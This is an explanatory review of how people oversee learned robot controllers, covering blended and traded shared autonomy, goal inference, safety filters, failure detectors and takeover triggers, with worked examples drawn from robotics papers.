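# Shared Autonomy and Anomaly Detection for Human Oversight of Learned Robots

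## What does it mean for a person to oversee a learned robot?

A person oversees a robot when they can find out that it is going wrong and can change what it does next. This is fairly simple on a traditional assembly line, because the robot repeats movements that engineers programmed in advance. Many newer robots use controllers learned from recorded examples, and nobody can list beforehand all the ways such a controller will fail. Engineers have built two safeguards for these robots. Shared autonomy lets a person and the robot's controller jointly determine what the robot does. Failure and anomaly detection software runs alongside the controller and warns the person when something looks wrong.

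*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which both would be useful. A robot arm picks up a block with a loose grip and drops it where the gripper can hardly reach. The arm keeps trying to grasp the block and missing until the run times out. Stopping the arm and resetting the scene would have finished the task sooner, even counting the time the reset takes.

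For a person to rescue that run, someone or some software must first notice that the block has left the gripper. An alert must then reach the person, who may be across the room or minding other robots. The person must decide whether to intervene or leave the arm alone, since robots sometimes pick up a dropped object unaided. If the person intervenes, perhaps by pressing reset or steering the gripper to the block, they must then hand control back with the robot in a position from which its controller can finish the job. A failure at any step loses the run. For example, an accurate warning may arrive after the block is out of reach, or the arm may drop the block again as soon as the person lets go, however quick the rescue was.

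### Why the arm keeps trying

The arm moves under a learned policy, a controller, trained on data, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that the most convincing results in robot manipulation have come from imitation. People operate the robot through a task many times, and a computer records each observation $o_t$ (mostly camera images) and the action $a_t$ that the person commanded at that moment. Behavioural cloning then trains a neural network to assign the highest possible probability to the recorded actions, given the recorded observations.

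A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy of this sort that also takes a written instruction. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The model receives images from a camera facing the scene and a camera on the wrist, a reading of the arm's state, and an instruction, such as to open the top drawer. It outputs actions, each consisting of a small change in the gripper's position and angle and a command to open or close it. The arm carries out twenty of these actions a second.

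This training does not require the policy to check whether a grasp worked. Liu and colleagues show a robot that misses a bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed its gripper.

The training data explain a good deal of this. Demonstrators mostly record successes, so the examples contain few mistakes or corrections. The winning robot in a 2025 household-robot competition, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), would close its gripper on nothing and then freeze, because its training data held almost no examples of a closed gripper opening again. The team added a handwritten rule that fully opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed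 in training. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. The rule is a simple form of oversight that runs without a person, and it worked because the team already knew which failure to look for.

Some newer controllers produce output that is easier for a person to read. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) covers early tests of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as a robot controller. In one run with only a wrist camera, the model's output included a remark that the object had slipped during the lift, and further grasp attempts followed. An overseer could at least read that remark, but it comes from a single run, and a typical VLA outputs only movement commands.

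### Action chunks and compounding error

Most current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements computed from a single observation. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy receives new images. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a chunk holds eight actions at twenty per second, so the robot moves for 0.4 seconds without new images. If the block slips just after a chunk begins, the robot still carries out the rest of the chunk as planned.

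Chunking is popular because it makes policies better at ordinary tasks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared policies on 90 simulated tasks and found 68.9% success when the policy chose one action at a time and 89.2% with chunks. Chunking helps partly because it limits compounding error, the central weakness of learning by imitation.

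A policy never copies its demonstrators perfectly, so the gripper arrives a few millimetres off. The next camera image then differs slightly from the training data, which makes the policy's next action a little worse and moves the arm further from what the demonstrators did. This compounding error continues until the arm is somewhere no demonstrator ever took it. Even at the start, there is little margin for error. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes typical grasp errors to misalignments of less than a centimetre or a slightly wrong roll of the wrist.

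In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow much faster when a program imitates continuous actions, such as robot movements, than when it imitates discrete choices, such as chess moves or words. With discrete choices, errors grow at worst as a polynomial in the number of steps. For continuous actions, they constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for every training method that uses only the expert's recordings, even when the physical system is stable, so that a small push would normally die away by itself. The result does not necessarily apply to more elaborate policies, including those that use chunks.

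Lazzati and colleagues calculate how much issuing several actions per observation can help. Let $H$ be the number of steps in the task and $\varepsilon$ the policy's error on the demonstrators' data. In the worst case, a policy that picks one action at a time falls short of the demonstrator by an amount that grows like $2^H\varepsilon$. Issuing a chunk of $k$ actions per observation reduces this growth to $(k+1)^{H/k}\varepsilon$, provided that the policy predicts the whole chunk well. For a task of 40 steps and chunks of eight, the factor falls from about a trillion to 59,049. These are worst-case factors for idealised systems. On the 90 simulated tasks, even the policy that chose one action at a time had a 68.9% success rate, far better than such a factor would suggest.

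The surprising part of their analysis is where the benefit comes from. A policy that chose a fresh action at every step, but always from a slightly old image, reached 94.0% on the same 90 tasks. An older image shows the robot before its latest errors have accumulated, so it looks more like the training data. (On some harder tasks the delay alone was not enough, and full chunks still won.)

Acting on old observations complicates oversight, because a robot that has dropped something needs current information to recover. Liu and colleagues varied the number of actions executed per observation from 4 to 32 and found that policies recovered from failures less often as the number rose. At 32 actions, the arm moves for 1.6 seconds before the next observation.

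In their main result, OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, completed 97.1% of standard simulated tasks but only 20.8% when it started from scenes in which an earlier run had already gone wrong. This suggests that a policy's competence depends heavily on staying near its training. The contrast somewhat overstates that dependence, since the benchmark includes only scenes where carrying on as before is not enough, which makes them hard by selection. The result still matters for handing back control, because the policy that resumes after a rescue is the same one that failed, and its chances depend heavily on how ordinary the scene looks when the person lets go. Repeated attempts can also make the scene worse before the person steps in. In one example, the robot should have moved a bowl out of the way of a bottle, but it kept reaching for the bottle and pushed the bowl into an even more awkward place.

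### Unfamiliar scenes and failing runs

An anomaly is a situation or behaviour unlike those the robot was trained or calibrated on. A failure is a run that does not achieve its goal. One occurs without the other often enough that they need separate terms, and software cannot reliably detect failures by watching only for anomalies.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on 481 variants of standard tasks, deliberately made unfamiliar by changing such things as the placement of objects, their appearance or the robot's starting pose. The robot finished the task in 415 of them. The paper's totals imply 3 failures in 300 control runs on unaltered scenes, which were split between OpenVLA-OFT and a second VLA. Unfamiliarity therefore raised the risk of failure from about 1% to about 14%, but a person who stopped the robot at every unfamiliar scene would have interrupted a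 success about six times out of seven.

Failures in familiar conditions often happen when the gripper makes contact with an object. In the real-robot trials of *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), the more frequent kind of failure was a bad grasp of the correct object, where the object slipped or the fingers knocked against it. A failure may not show in the policy's own behaviour either. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a recovery system that intervenes when the policy's proposed actions disagree with one another, and it shows runs that failed even though the actions stayed consistent.

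### Counting alarms

A failure detector computes a score from the robot's observations and actions so far, and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a set threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) formally defines the alarm time in the usual way as $T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$, where $s(\tau_t)$ is the score at time $t$ and $\delta$ is the threshold. If the alarm never sounds, $T_\delta$ is infinity.

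Two rates describe such a detector. The detection rate is the share of failing runs in which it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the same share among runs that would have succeeded. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either, so neither is very informative alone.

The counts below are published rates for one of the simpler detectors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested, scaled to 1,000 runs and rounded. The detector flags a gripper that has stopped making progress, and the rates are for OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes. The experimenters let every run continue to its end, so they could check what would have happened without an intervention.

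| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 120 | 17 | 137 |
| Run succeeds | 63 | 800 | 863 |
| Total | 183 | 817 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 120 out of 137, or about 88%, and the false-alarm rate is 63 out of 863, or about 7%. The person overseeing the robot doesn't see these rates directly. They receive 183 alarms, about a third of which are false.

That last proportion depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the detector kept the same two rates in familiar scenes, where only about 1% of runs fail. Of 1,000 runs, ten would fail and nine of those would set off the alarm, along with roughly 72 runs that were going well. The person would then get eight false alarms for each real one, and would have less reason to believe any given alarm than if the robot failed more often.

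The detection rate also doesn't show how late the alarms came. On failing runs in these tests, the alarm came on average at step 133 of 220. Every failure in this simulated data set was a timeout, so the counts don't measure broken objects or injured people.

### Supervisory, traded and blended control

Engineers had to work out how to divide control between a person and a machine long before robots learned from data. The early problem was distance, because a person who steers a faraway robot directly sees the result of each movement late and corrects it later still. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace one influential answer to Ferrell and Sheridan, who proposed supervisory control for settings where direct control was not feasible. The person gives the robot a goal and reviews the outcome, while a computer at the robot's end handles the moment-to-moment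 loop between sensors and motors. Delay then slows the person's orders but does not disturb the robot's motion.

Shared control followed in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in work on operating robots for space stations. The computer inferred the intended task from the operator's commands and adjusted the movement to suit it. Writers of the time classed this as supervisory control, alongside traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns. The term "shared autonomy" entered the robotics literature almost twenty years later. An early example was ROTEX, a space robot experiment that the German space agency DLR developed in the early 1990s. The robot used local sensor feedback to do fine work such as turning a shaft, while people directed the rest.

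Researchers have never settled on separate meanings for "shared control" and "shared autonomy". According to Hagenow and colleagues, publications from the ROTEX period already used the terms interchangeably. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to reserve "shared autonomy" for robots that adjust their own level of autonomy and "shared control" for arrangements where a person sets it. The distinction is sensible, but it did not catch on. Selvaggio himself co-authored the later survey with Hagenow, which again treats the terms as equivalent.

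From here on, "shared autonomy" means any arrangement in which a person and the robot's controller both determine what the robot does, whatever term the original paper used. Under blended control, the robot combines the two commands at the same moment, for instance as a weighted average. Under traded control, the person and the robot take turns, and a takeover is the moment when control passes from the robot to the person. Among 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues counted 32 that blended inputs, 12 that traded control, and 14 that used supervisory control.

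The supervisor would handle the dropped block differently under each arrangement. A supervisor who has typed an instruction to a VLA can look away, which is much of the appeal, but then depends on an alert to learn that the block has fallen. With traded control available, the same person can take the joystick, fetch the block and let the policy resume, but either change of control can go wrong. Under blended control, the person keeps a hand on the joystick throughout, so they would probably feel or see the slip at once and could correct it without a formal takeover. However, they have to attend to the robot for the entire run and steer alongside a policy that may still be reaching for where the block used to be.

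## How do a person and a robot steer at the same time?

A robot arm usually has six or seven joints, while a joystick moves in two or three directions. Someone who steers the arm by joystick alone has to guide the gripper a little at a time, and small slips of the hand also move the gripper. Blended control compensates for the poor interface by letting the robot's own command correct such slips. In an early example from 1963, Goertz proposed radioactive-material manipulators that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise.

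Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, brought many such methods under one formula. While the arm moves, their program repeats four steps. It reads the person's command $u_{\text{human}}$, for instance the direction and speed that a joystick requests. It infers which object the person wants to reach. It computes the command $u_{\text{robot}}$ that would take the gripper there. Finally, it sends the motors a weighted average of the two commands:

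$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the person steers alone, to 1, where the robot does. Older methods are special cases of this blending. A "virtual fixture", which pulls the gripper towards a fixed path as a ruler guides a pencil, blends the person's command with a copy of it projected onto the path. A force field that pushes the gripper away from obstacles is a blend with a constant $\alpha$.

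### Inferring the goal

The simplest way to infer the goal is to pick the object nearest the gripper. This ignores where the gripper came from, which is often the better clue.

Suppose the person has moved the gripper 20 cm. The cup was 40 cm from the gripper and is now 35 cm away, and the bottle was 60 cm away and is now 41 cm away. Reaching the cup by this route would take 15 cm more than going straight there from the start (20 + 35 − 40), but reaching the bottle would take only 1 cm more (20 + 41 − 60). The person is therefore more likely to want the bottle, even though the cup is nearer.

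Dragan and Srinivasa turn this intuition into a probability. Let $S$ be the starting point, $U$ the current point and $C$ the cost of a movement, such as its length. In its simplest form, their estimate for each goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto \exp\big(-[\,C(S \to U) + C(U \to G) - C(S \to G)\,]\big)\,P(G)$$

The term in brackets is the detour, and $P(G)$ is the goal's probability before the movement began. If the two objects were equally likely at the start, and each 10 cm of detour divides a goal's probability by about 2.7, the bottle now has about an 80% probability of being the goal.

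The method assumes that people move roughly efficiently towards what they want, but they often don't. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants moved one joint at a time, which splits the task into easier steps but sends the gripper along a path that doesn't point towards any particular object. Objects in a line can also mislead the method. If the bottle stands directly behind the cup, a small wobble on the way counts more against the cup than against the bottle, so the estimate shifts towards the bottle even when the person wants the cup.

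Once the program has a goal, it plans a movement towards it. This movement need not resemble the person's own, because assistance is meant to carry out what the person wants, and a shaky or indirect command is only evidence of that.

### Setting the weight

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that $\alpha$ should rise with confidence in the inferred goal. In their experiment, they calculated confidence from distance as $c = \max(0, 1 - d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the inferred goal and $D$ is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With a cut-off of 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm from the bottle and 0.75 at 10 cm.

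A second choice is how to turn confidence into a weight. One study, with only eight participants, compared two settings. The "timid" setting raised $\alpha$ with confidence but capped it below 1, so the person always kept some influence. The "aggressive" setting gave the robot full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Which is better depends on how often the robot's inference is wrong. In this study, the aggressive setting saved time overall if the robot was wrong in fewer than about 16% of cases.

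Distance is a crude measure of confidence, because the gripper can be very close to the wrong object. The program could use the estimated probability of the goal instead, but any mistake in the model of how people move would affect that estimate. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), the same researchers concluded that the weight should also depend on confidence in the user, and even on who the user is. A skilled operator doing an easy task needs less help than a novice working at the edge of the arm's reach, however certain the robot is of the goal.

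### When the average is worse than either command

Blending assumes that a command halfway between two good commands is also good. This fails when there are two separate ways to do the task. Suppose that a box stands between the gripper and the bottle. The person steers left of the box at an angle $\theta$, and the robot steers right of it at the same angle and the same speed $v$. Writing each command as a forward part and a leftward part, the blend is

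$$u = (1-\alpha)\,(v\cos\theta,\; v\sin\theta) + \alpha\,(v\cos\theta,\; -v\sin\theta) = \big(v\cos\theta,\; (1-2\alpha)\,v\sin\theta\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the leftward part is zero, so the gripper drives straight into the box even though the person and the robot each had a safe plan.

Moving $\alpha$ a little away from 0.5 does not help much. Suppose the front of the box is 50 cm ahead and extends 20 cm to either side, and $\theta$ is 30 degrees. Either command alone would move the gripper about 29 cm sideways by the time it reaches the box, enough to clear it. The blend clears the box only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.15 or above about 0.85. Values in between, which cover most of what people would call sharing control, lead to a collision if neither the person nor the robot changes course.

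A person who sees the gripper heading for the box will push the joystick harder to the left, if it can go any further. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, whatever state the robot is in, the person can find a next command that moves it, unless the robot exactly cancels every possible command or holds still with full control. But the theorem only rules out getting stuck, so it doesn't help when the robot is moving steadily towards a box.

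### Planning without settling on one goal

Inferring a goal first and blending afterwards has another weakness, which is that the robot gives little help until it is fairly sure of the goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead had the robot plan while the goal was still uncertain. They treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when something important is hidden. Here the hidden quantity is the goal, and the person's commands are clues to it. Ideally the robot would take the action with the lowest expected cost of finishing the task, but computing this exactly is intractable. Hindsight optimisation approximates it by working out the cost for each goal as if the goal were about to become known, then averaging over the goals:

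$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \sum_G P(G)\,Q_G(s,a)$$

Here $Q_G(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then finishing as well as possible if $G$ is the goal. Suppose the cup and the bottle stand next to each other on a far shelf, and each has a 50% probability of being the goal. A program that waits until it is confident of the goal leaves the person to steer the robot across the room without help. The planner moves the robot towards the shelf at once, since that lowers the cost for both goals.

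Averaging costs is also safer than averaging commands. If hitting the box has a high cost under every goal, the planner will not choose the middle path. It may still go right when the person wants to go left, because both routes lead to the same bottle and the goals don't specify a route. The approximation also assigns no value to moving just to find out what the person wants, since it assumes that the goal is about to become clear anyway.

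The planner still needs a list of possible goals. In 2018 Reddy and colleagues did without one by using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards which actions work out well in the long run. The robot follows the person's commands but keeps to actions with high long-term value. This method does not need a model of what people want or how they move. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey point out in *SARI* that when a person attempts a task the training did not cover, this restriction overrides correct commands and may push the robot into the wrong task.

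### Changing the command only for safety

Another group of controllers makes no guess about the goal at all. They pass the person's command through unchanged unless it would break a safety rule, and then alter it as little as possible. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, compute the robot's command by solving

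$$\min_u \;\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u - u_{\text{human}})^\top Q\,(u - u_{\text{human}}) \quad \text{such that the next state stays in } \mathcal{S}$$

The matrix $Q$ sets how much a change in each direction counts. The set $\mathcal{S}$ excludes states from which the robot can no longer avoid a collision, even if it hasn't hit anything yet. For example, a gripper travelling at 5 cm per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.25 mm to stop, so if it is 1 mm from a wall and approaching at that speed, it will hit the wall. From any state inside $\mathcal{S}$, some permitted command keeps the robot inside, whatever the disturbance, as long as the disturbance stays within a known bound. Chaubey and colleagues compute such sets in advance, so the robot only has to look one step ahead while it moves.

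The box from the earlier example needs special treatment because the safe space around it has a hole in the middle. The program defines a position outside the box as one beyond at least one of its sides, and gives each side an on-off variable. The solver can then choose whichever side requires the smallest change to the person's steering. If the person steers safely to the left, no change is needed and the robot goes left. The averaging failure can't occur because there is no second plan to average with.

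In a test, a real arm carried a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide, leaving 6.5 mm on each side. Allowing for position errors of up to 3 mm reduced the usable gap to about 3.5 mm. The controller altered the person's command near the walls and followed it almost exactly elsewhere. It also held the peg to its speed limit.

The guarantee holds only if the controller knows the shape and position of each obstacle and the robot's motion follows known linear equations. The worst-case computing time also grows exponentially with the number of obstacle sides, although the solver averaged under 2 milliseconds per step in a simulated maze with five rectangular obstacles. Avoiding obstacles is also only part of most tasks. If a person reaches for the wrong cup or loses their grip on a block, that breaks no constraint, so the controller does nothing. But the guarantee holds for any incoming command,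 so an engineer could in principle use the same controller to filter the output of a learned policy.

### Returning control on unfamiliar tasks

SARI, a method by Jonnavittula and colleagues, is based on the observation that people who use an assistive arm every day repeat the same tasks, such as opening the fridge. The robot starts without a list of goals, records the person's commands each time, and learns to help with the tasks that recur.

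One neural network, the encoder, takes the person's commands so far and compresses them into a short code for the task. A second network uses this code and the arm's position to predict what the person would do next. The two train together on past recordings, and their prediction becomes the robot's command. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell real recordings from distorted copies, and its output sets the weight in the blending rule. The weight approaches 1 when the person's behaviour looks familiar, so the robot does most of the steering, and falls towards 0 when it doesn't, leaving the person to steer alone. The robot retrains between uses, so new tasks can become familiar.

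The design also addresses a feedback loop. If the robot moves towards the fridge and then treats that movement as evidence that the person wants the fridge, it will become more confident in any guess it acts on. SARI's encoder therefore receives the person's commands but not the robot's. The separation is incomplete because the recording also includes the arm's positions, which the robot helped determine.

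The dangerous case is a new task that resembles an old one. Suppose that the robot has learned to reach for the fridge handle at position $g$, and the person now wants a cup at $g^{*}$. If each pushes towards their own target in proportion to the remaining distance, the arm comes to rest where the two pushes cancel:

$$(1-\alpha)(g^{*}-s) + \alpha(g-s) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |g^{*}-s| = \alpha\,|g^{*}-g|$$

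If the cup is 30 cm from the handle and the robot wrongly holds a weight of 0.8, the arm stalls 24 cm short of the cup. This is the averaging problem again, except that the arm stalls between two targets instead of colliding. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with $\alpha$ replaced by the highest weight the designer allows. Lowering that maximum reduces the worst error but leaves the person more work on every familiar task.

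When the discriminator works well, the bound is much tighter. In the paper's one-dimensional example, where the person's commands have a standard deviation of 1 for both the old and new goals, the expected error peaks at about 12 cm when the goals are roughly 1.4 metres apart. It falls to about a millimetre at 5 metres, because the person's commands then look nothing like the old ones. The analysis also implies that consistent past demonstrations help, since they make departures from habit easier to recognise. It assumes that the networks learn perfectly, so real errors could be larger.

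### Blending with a vision-language-action model

With a VLA, the person can state the goal in words, so nobody has to list the possible goals in advance. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves a pretrained VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$ unchanged and applies Dragan and Srinivasa's rule to its output. It blends the parts of each command that move and rotate the gripper. When the joystick is idle, the VLA has full control.

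They compared three ways to set the weight while the joystick is active. The first sets $\alpha$ to 0, so the person overrides the policy completely, which is traded control in the terms used here. The second fixes $\alpha$ at 0.5. The third measures how far the two commands agree, using the cosine of the angle $\phi$ between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\phi}}$$

The VLA has nearly all the control when its command and the person's point the same way, and the person has nearly all of it when the commands point in opposite directions. This lets the person correct the policy when it is heading somewhere wrong, which the fixed blend may not. In one simulated task, the person had to keep moving in the direction opposite to the VLA's, and equal and opposite commands cancel out under the fixed blend.

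The box shows where the agreement rule does not work well. The values below apply when the person and the VLA steer to opposite sides at equal angles and speeds, and neither rotates the gripper.

| Angle between commands | Weight on the VLA | Where the gripper goes |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.95 | Round the VLA's side |
| 90° | 0.50 | Straight into the box |
| 120° | 0.05 | Round the person's side |

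When the disagreement is 60 degrees, the gripper is safe but goes the way the person did not choose. For the box described earlier, disagreements between about 80 and 97 degrees end in a collision. This is still much better than the fixed blend, which hits the box at any angle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the remaining problem and note that the person can back the gripper out by steering against the policy's direction of travel.

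Commands to open and close the gripper can't be sensibly averaged, so the person's command locks the gripper instead. On the real robot, the policy can't change the gripper for five seconds after the person opens or closes it. This prevents the policy from immediately releasing a dropped block that the person has just picked back up.

The program blends in the person's input after the VLA has chosen its actions, so the person can correct the robot quickly. On the real arm, the program reads the joystick 15 times a second, while the VLA computes a new chunk of eight actions about twice a second, so a correction can take effect in the middle of a chunk. The correction reaches the VLA only through the next camera image, which shows the gripper off its planned path. Until then, the VLA's half of the blend still follows the old plan.

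*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same VLA but feeds the person's command into the process that generates its actions. The person speaks an instruction, a speech-recognition model turns it into text, and the VLA makes the large reaching movements alone. Since VLAs often fail at the moment of contact, a small network checks the wrist-camera images for signs that the gripper is about to grasp, insert or release something. If it detects them and the VLA is also about to open or close the gripper, the system holds the gripper still, shows a notice on the screen, vibrates the joystick and lets the person guide the movement. The person can also step in at any time by moving the joystick. The trigger responds to the stage of the task, whether or not anything is wrong, so it would not detect that the VLA was moving towards the wrong shelf.

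$\pi_{0.5}$ produces actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a plausible action chunk. Different random starts can lead to different plans, such as passing the box on the left or the right. Averaging fits these models poorly because it mixes the person's command with whichever plan the model happened to draw.

Assistron treats the joystick command $u$ as a noisy measurement of the action $a$ that the person wants, and applies Bayes' rule:

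$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a)$$

The term $p(a)$ is the probability that the VLA would choose action $a$ by itself, and $p(u \mid a)$ is higher for actions closer to the person's command. Suppose that the VLA alone would pass the box on the right 70% of the time and on the left 30%, always at 30 degrees, and the person steers 30 degrees left. If the software treats the joystick as accurate to about 20 degrees (one standard deviation), the probability of going left rises to 97%. The probability of going straight ahead stays at zero because the VLA would never do that by itself. If the assumed accuracy is 60 degrees instead, the probability of going left is only 41%, so the robot will probably go right despite the person's command. The assumed accuracy therefore determines how much authority the person has.

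In practice, the system can't list all the VLA's possible actions. At each generation step, it estimates the finished chunk $\hat{a}$ and pushes the numbers in the direction of $u - \hat{a}$, more strongly when it treats the joystick as accurate. Song and colleagues simplify the calculation so that it runs in real time, so the result only approximates Bayes' rule and isn't guaranteed to avoid collisions. In a test on one drawer task, the gripper took shorter paths with this method than with linear blending.

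Passing the command through the model takes time. The system uses a faster implementation and computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, so it can respond to new commands about 15 times a second, but these commands can't change the actions that run during each computation. The method also assumes that the person wants something the VLA might have done anyway. If the VLA has misunderstood the instruction and would never move towards the right object, the correction has little effect. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and falling back to direct joystick control.

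### What the person gives up

A person who steers a robot directly learns from every movement, because the robot does what their hand did. Blending weakens that connection. Under the aggressive setting, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the arm's motion without realising that they were no longer in control. The robot had inferred their goal correctly, so the arm moved as they wanted. But a person who thinks they are in control has no reason to watch for a wrong inference, and would discover one only when the arm began to move somewhere else.

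The more weight the robot's commands get, the less power the person has to correct it. At a weight of 0.9, pushing the joystick fully against a robot moving at full speed slows it by only a fifth compared with letting it drive alone. Regaining control depends on the weight falling when the person resists. It did in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, because moving away from the wrong object lowered the program's confidence. The agreement rule in SAPS lowers the weight immediately, while a fixed weight stays the same. A safety filter is designed to block some commands, which protects people from their own mistakes but also stops them from pushing through an obstacle that exists only in the robot's map.

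The robot loses information as well. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people steered less precisely when the assistance was aggressive, which made their goals harder to infer. A robot that helps more therefore has less evidence of whether its help is right. People may also dislike losing control in itself, and some who tried Javdani and colleagues' planner described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

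Showing people what the robot is doing can recover some of this. Assistron's screen notice and vibration signal that control has shifted, though they don't show how much of a joystick command reaches the arm. The design also affects what an investigator could learn after an accident. SAPS computes the person's command and the policy's command separately before combining them, so an investigator with a log of both could see which one steered towards the box. In Assistron, the person's command shapes the policy's action from the start, so an investigator would have to run the model again without the joystick input to estimate what the robot would have done alone.

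## How does control pass from the robot to a person and back?

Blended control keeps the person busy for the whole run, while traded control can free them for other work between takeovers. How much it frees them depends on whether the person or the robot starts the takeover.

### Takeovers that the person starts

The simplest interface lets a person override the robot for as long as they hold a button. Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, built one for an arm that scoops rice from one bowl and tips it into another. The arm runs under a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements much as $\pi_{0.5}$ does. The operator stands by with a virtual-reality controller. If the spoon is about to spill, the operator squeezes the trigger, and the arm immediately follows the controller's motion instead of the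 policy's commands. The operator brings the spoon to the second bowl, empties it and releases the trigger, and the policy continues from there.

The operator decides both when to step in and when the arm is ready to continue. This works well when one attentive expert supervises one robot. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) chose the same arrangement for Sirius, their system for supervising and retraining robots, because they wanted to guarantee that each task succeeded. However, the operator can do nothing else while supervising the robot.

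### Takeovers that the robot starts

Robots called for help long before they ran on learned policies. In the early 2010s, Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski programmed a PR2 research robot to fetch drinks from a refrigerator (*Failure Recovery with Shared Autonomy*). When a step failed, the robot usually tried to recover first, by redoing the preparations for that step or returning to an earlier one. It called a person if this did not work or if the step had often failed before. In 100 runs it needed a person 9 times, compared with 46 if it had called one at every failure. The program consisted of named steps, and the researchers assumed that the robot could tell when one had failed. A learned policy has no list of steps, so later systems needed other ways to decide when to call someone.

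Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, used two triggers for passing control from the robot to a person. (DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an older method of adding an expert's corrections to the training data.) The first trigger is the novelty of the situation. To estimate it, the researchers train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the demonstrations and measure how much the copies' proposed actions vary. The actions tend to vary more in unfamiliar situations.

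The second trigger is risk, which covers situations that are familiar but difficult, such as a ring wedged against the peg it should slide over. Another network estimates $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, the probability of finishing the task after taking action $a$ in state $s$, discounted so that a later finish counts for less. The risk is then

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

The robot requests a takeover when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The person chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. In a simulated test with this budget, novelty triggered takeovers at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, together nearly twice the budget. The budget reflects how busy the person is rather than how much danger there is. Because each threshold is a percentile, it flags about the same share of states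 whether the robot is nearly perfect or nearly useless.

In that test, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training on the takeovers, the policy succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 57 when the person had decided when to intervene during training and 24 when there had been no interventions. Removing either trigger reduced successes to 49. In a second study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks when the robots called them and 5.1 when they had to watch for trouble themselves, even though they also played a card-matching game between calls.

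The method has done less well on newer robots. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, tried it on a real arm with a VLA and found that it often interrupted runs that were going well. Their own method uses a separate, general-purpose model to estimate how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the camera images and the written instruction. The robot requests a takeover if this estimate drops sharply over a short window or fails to rise over a longer one. A block slipping from the gripper should trigger the first rule, and an arm that keeps missing the block should trigger the second. Because the estimate does not depend on the policy's inner workings, Li and colleagues could keep the same settings across four real tasks and successive policy updates.

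However, this method can respond to trouble only after it has begun. The longer window covers 225 steps, or about 11 seconds at the 20 steps per second common in these simulations. The robot can miss several grasps before it requests help, which would be too late if it were holding something fragile.

### Asking a question instead

Sometimes the robot only needs a person to answer a question. In an example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads the model's confidence in each. If more than one option remains plausible, the robot asks the person to choose.

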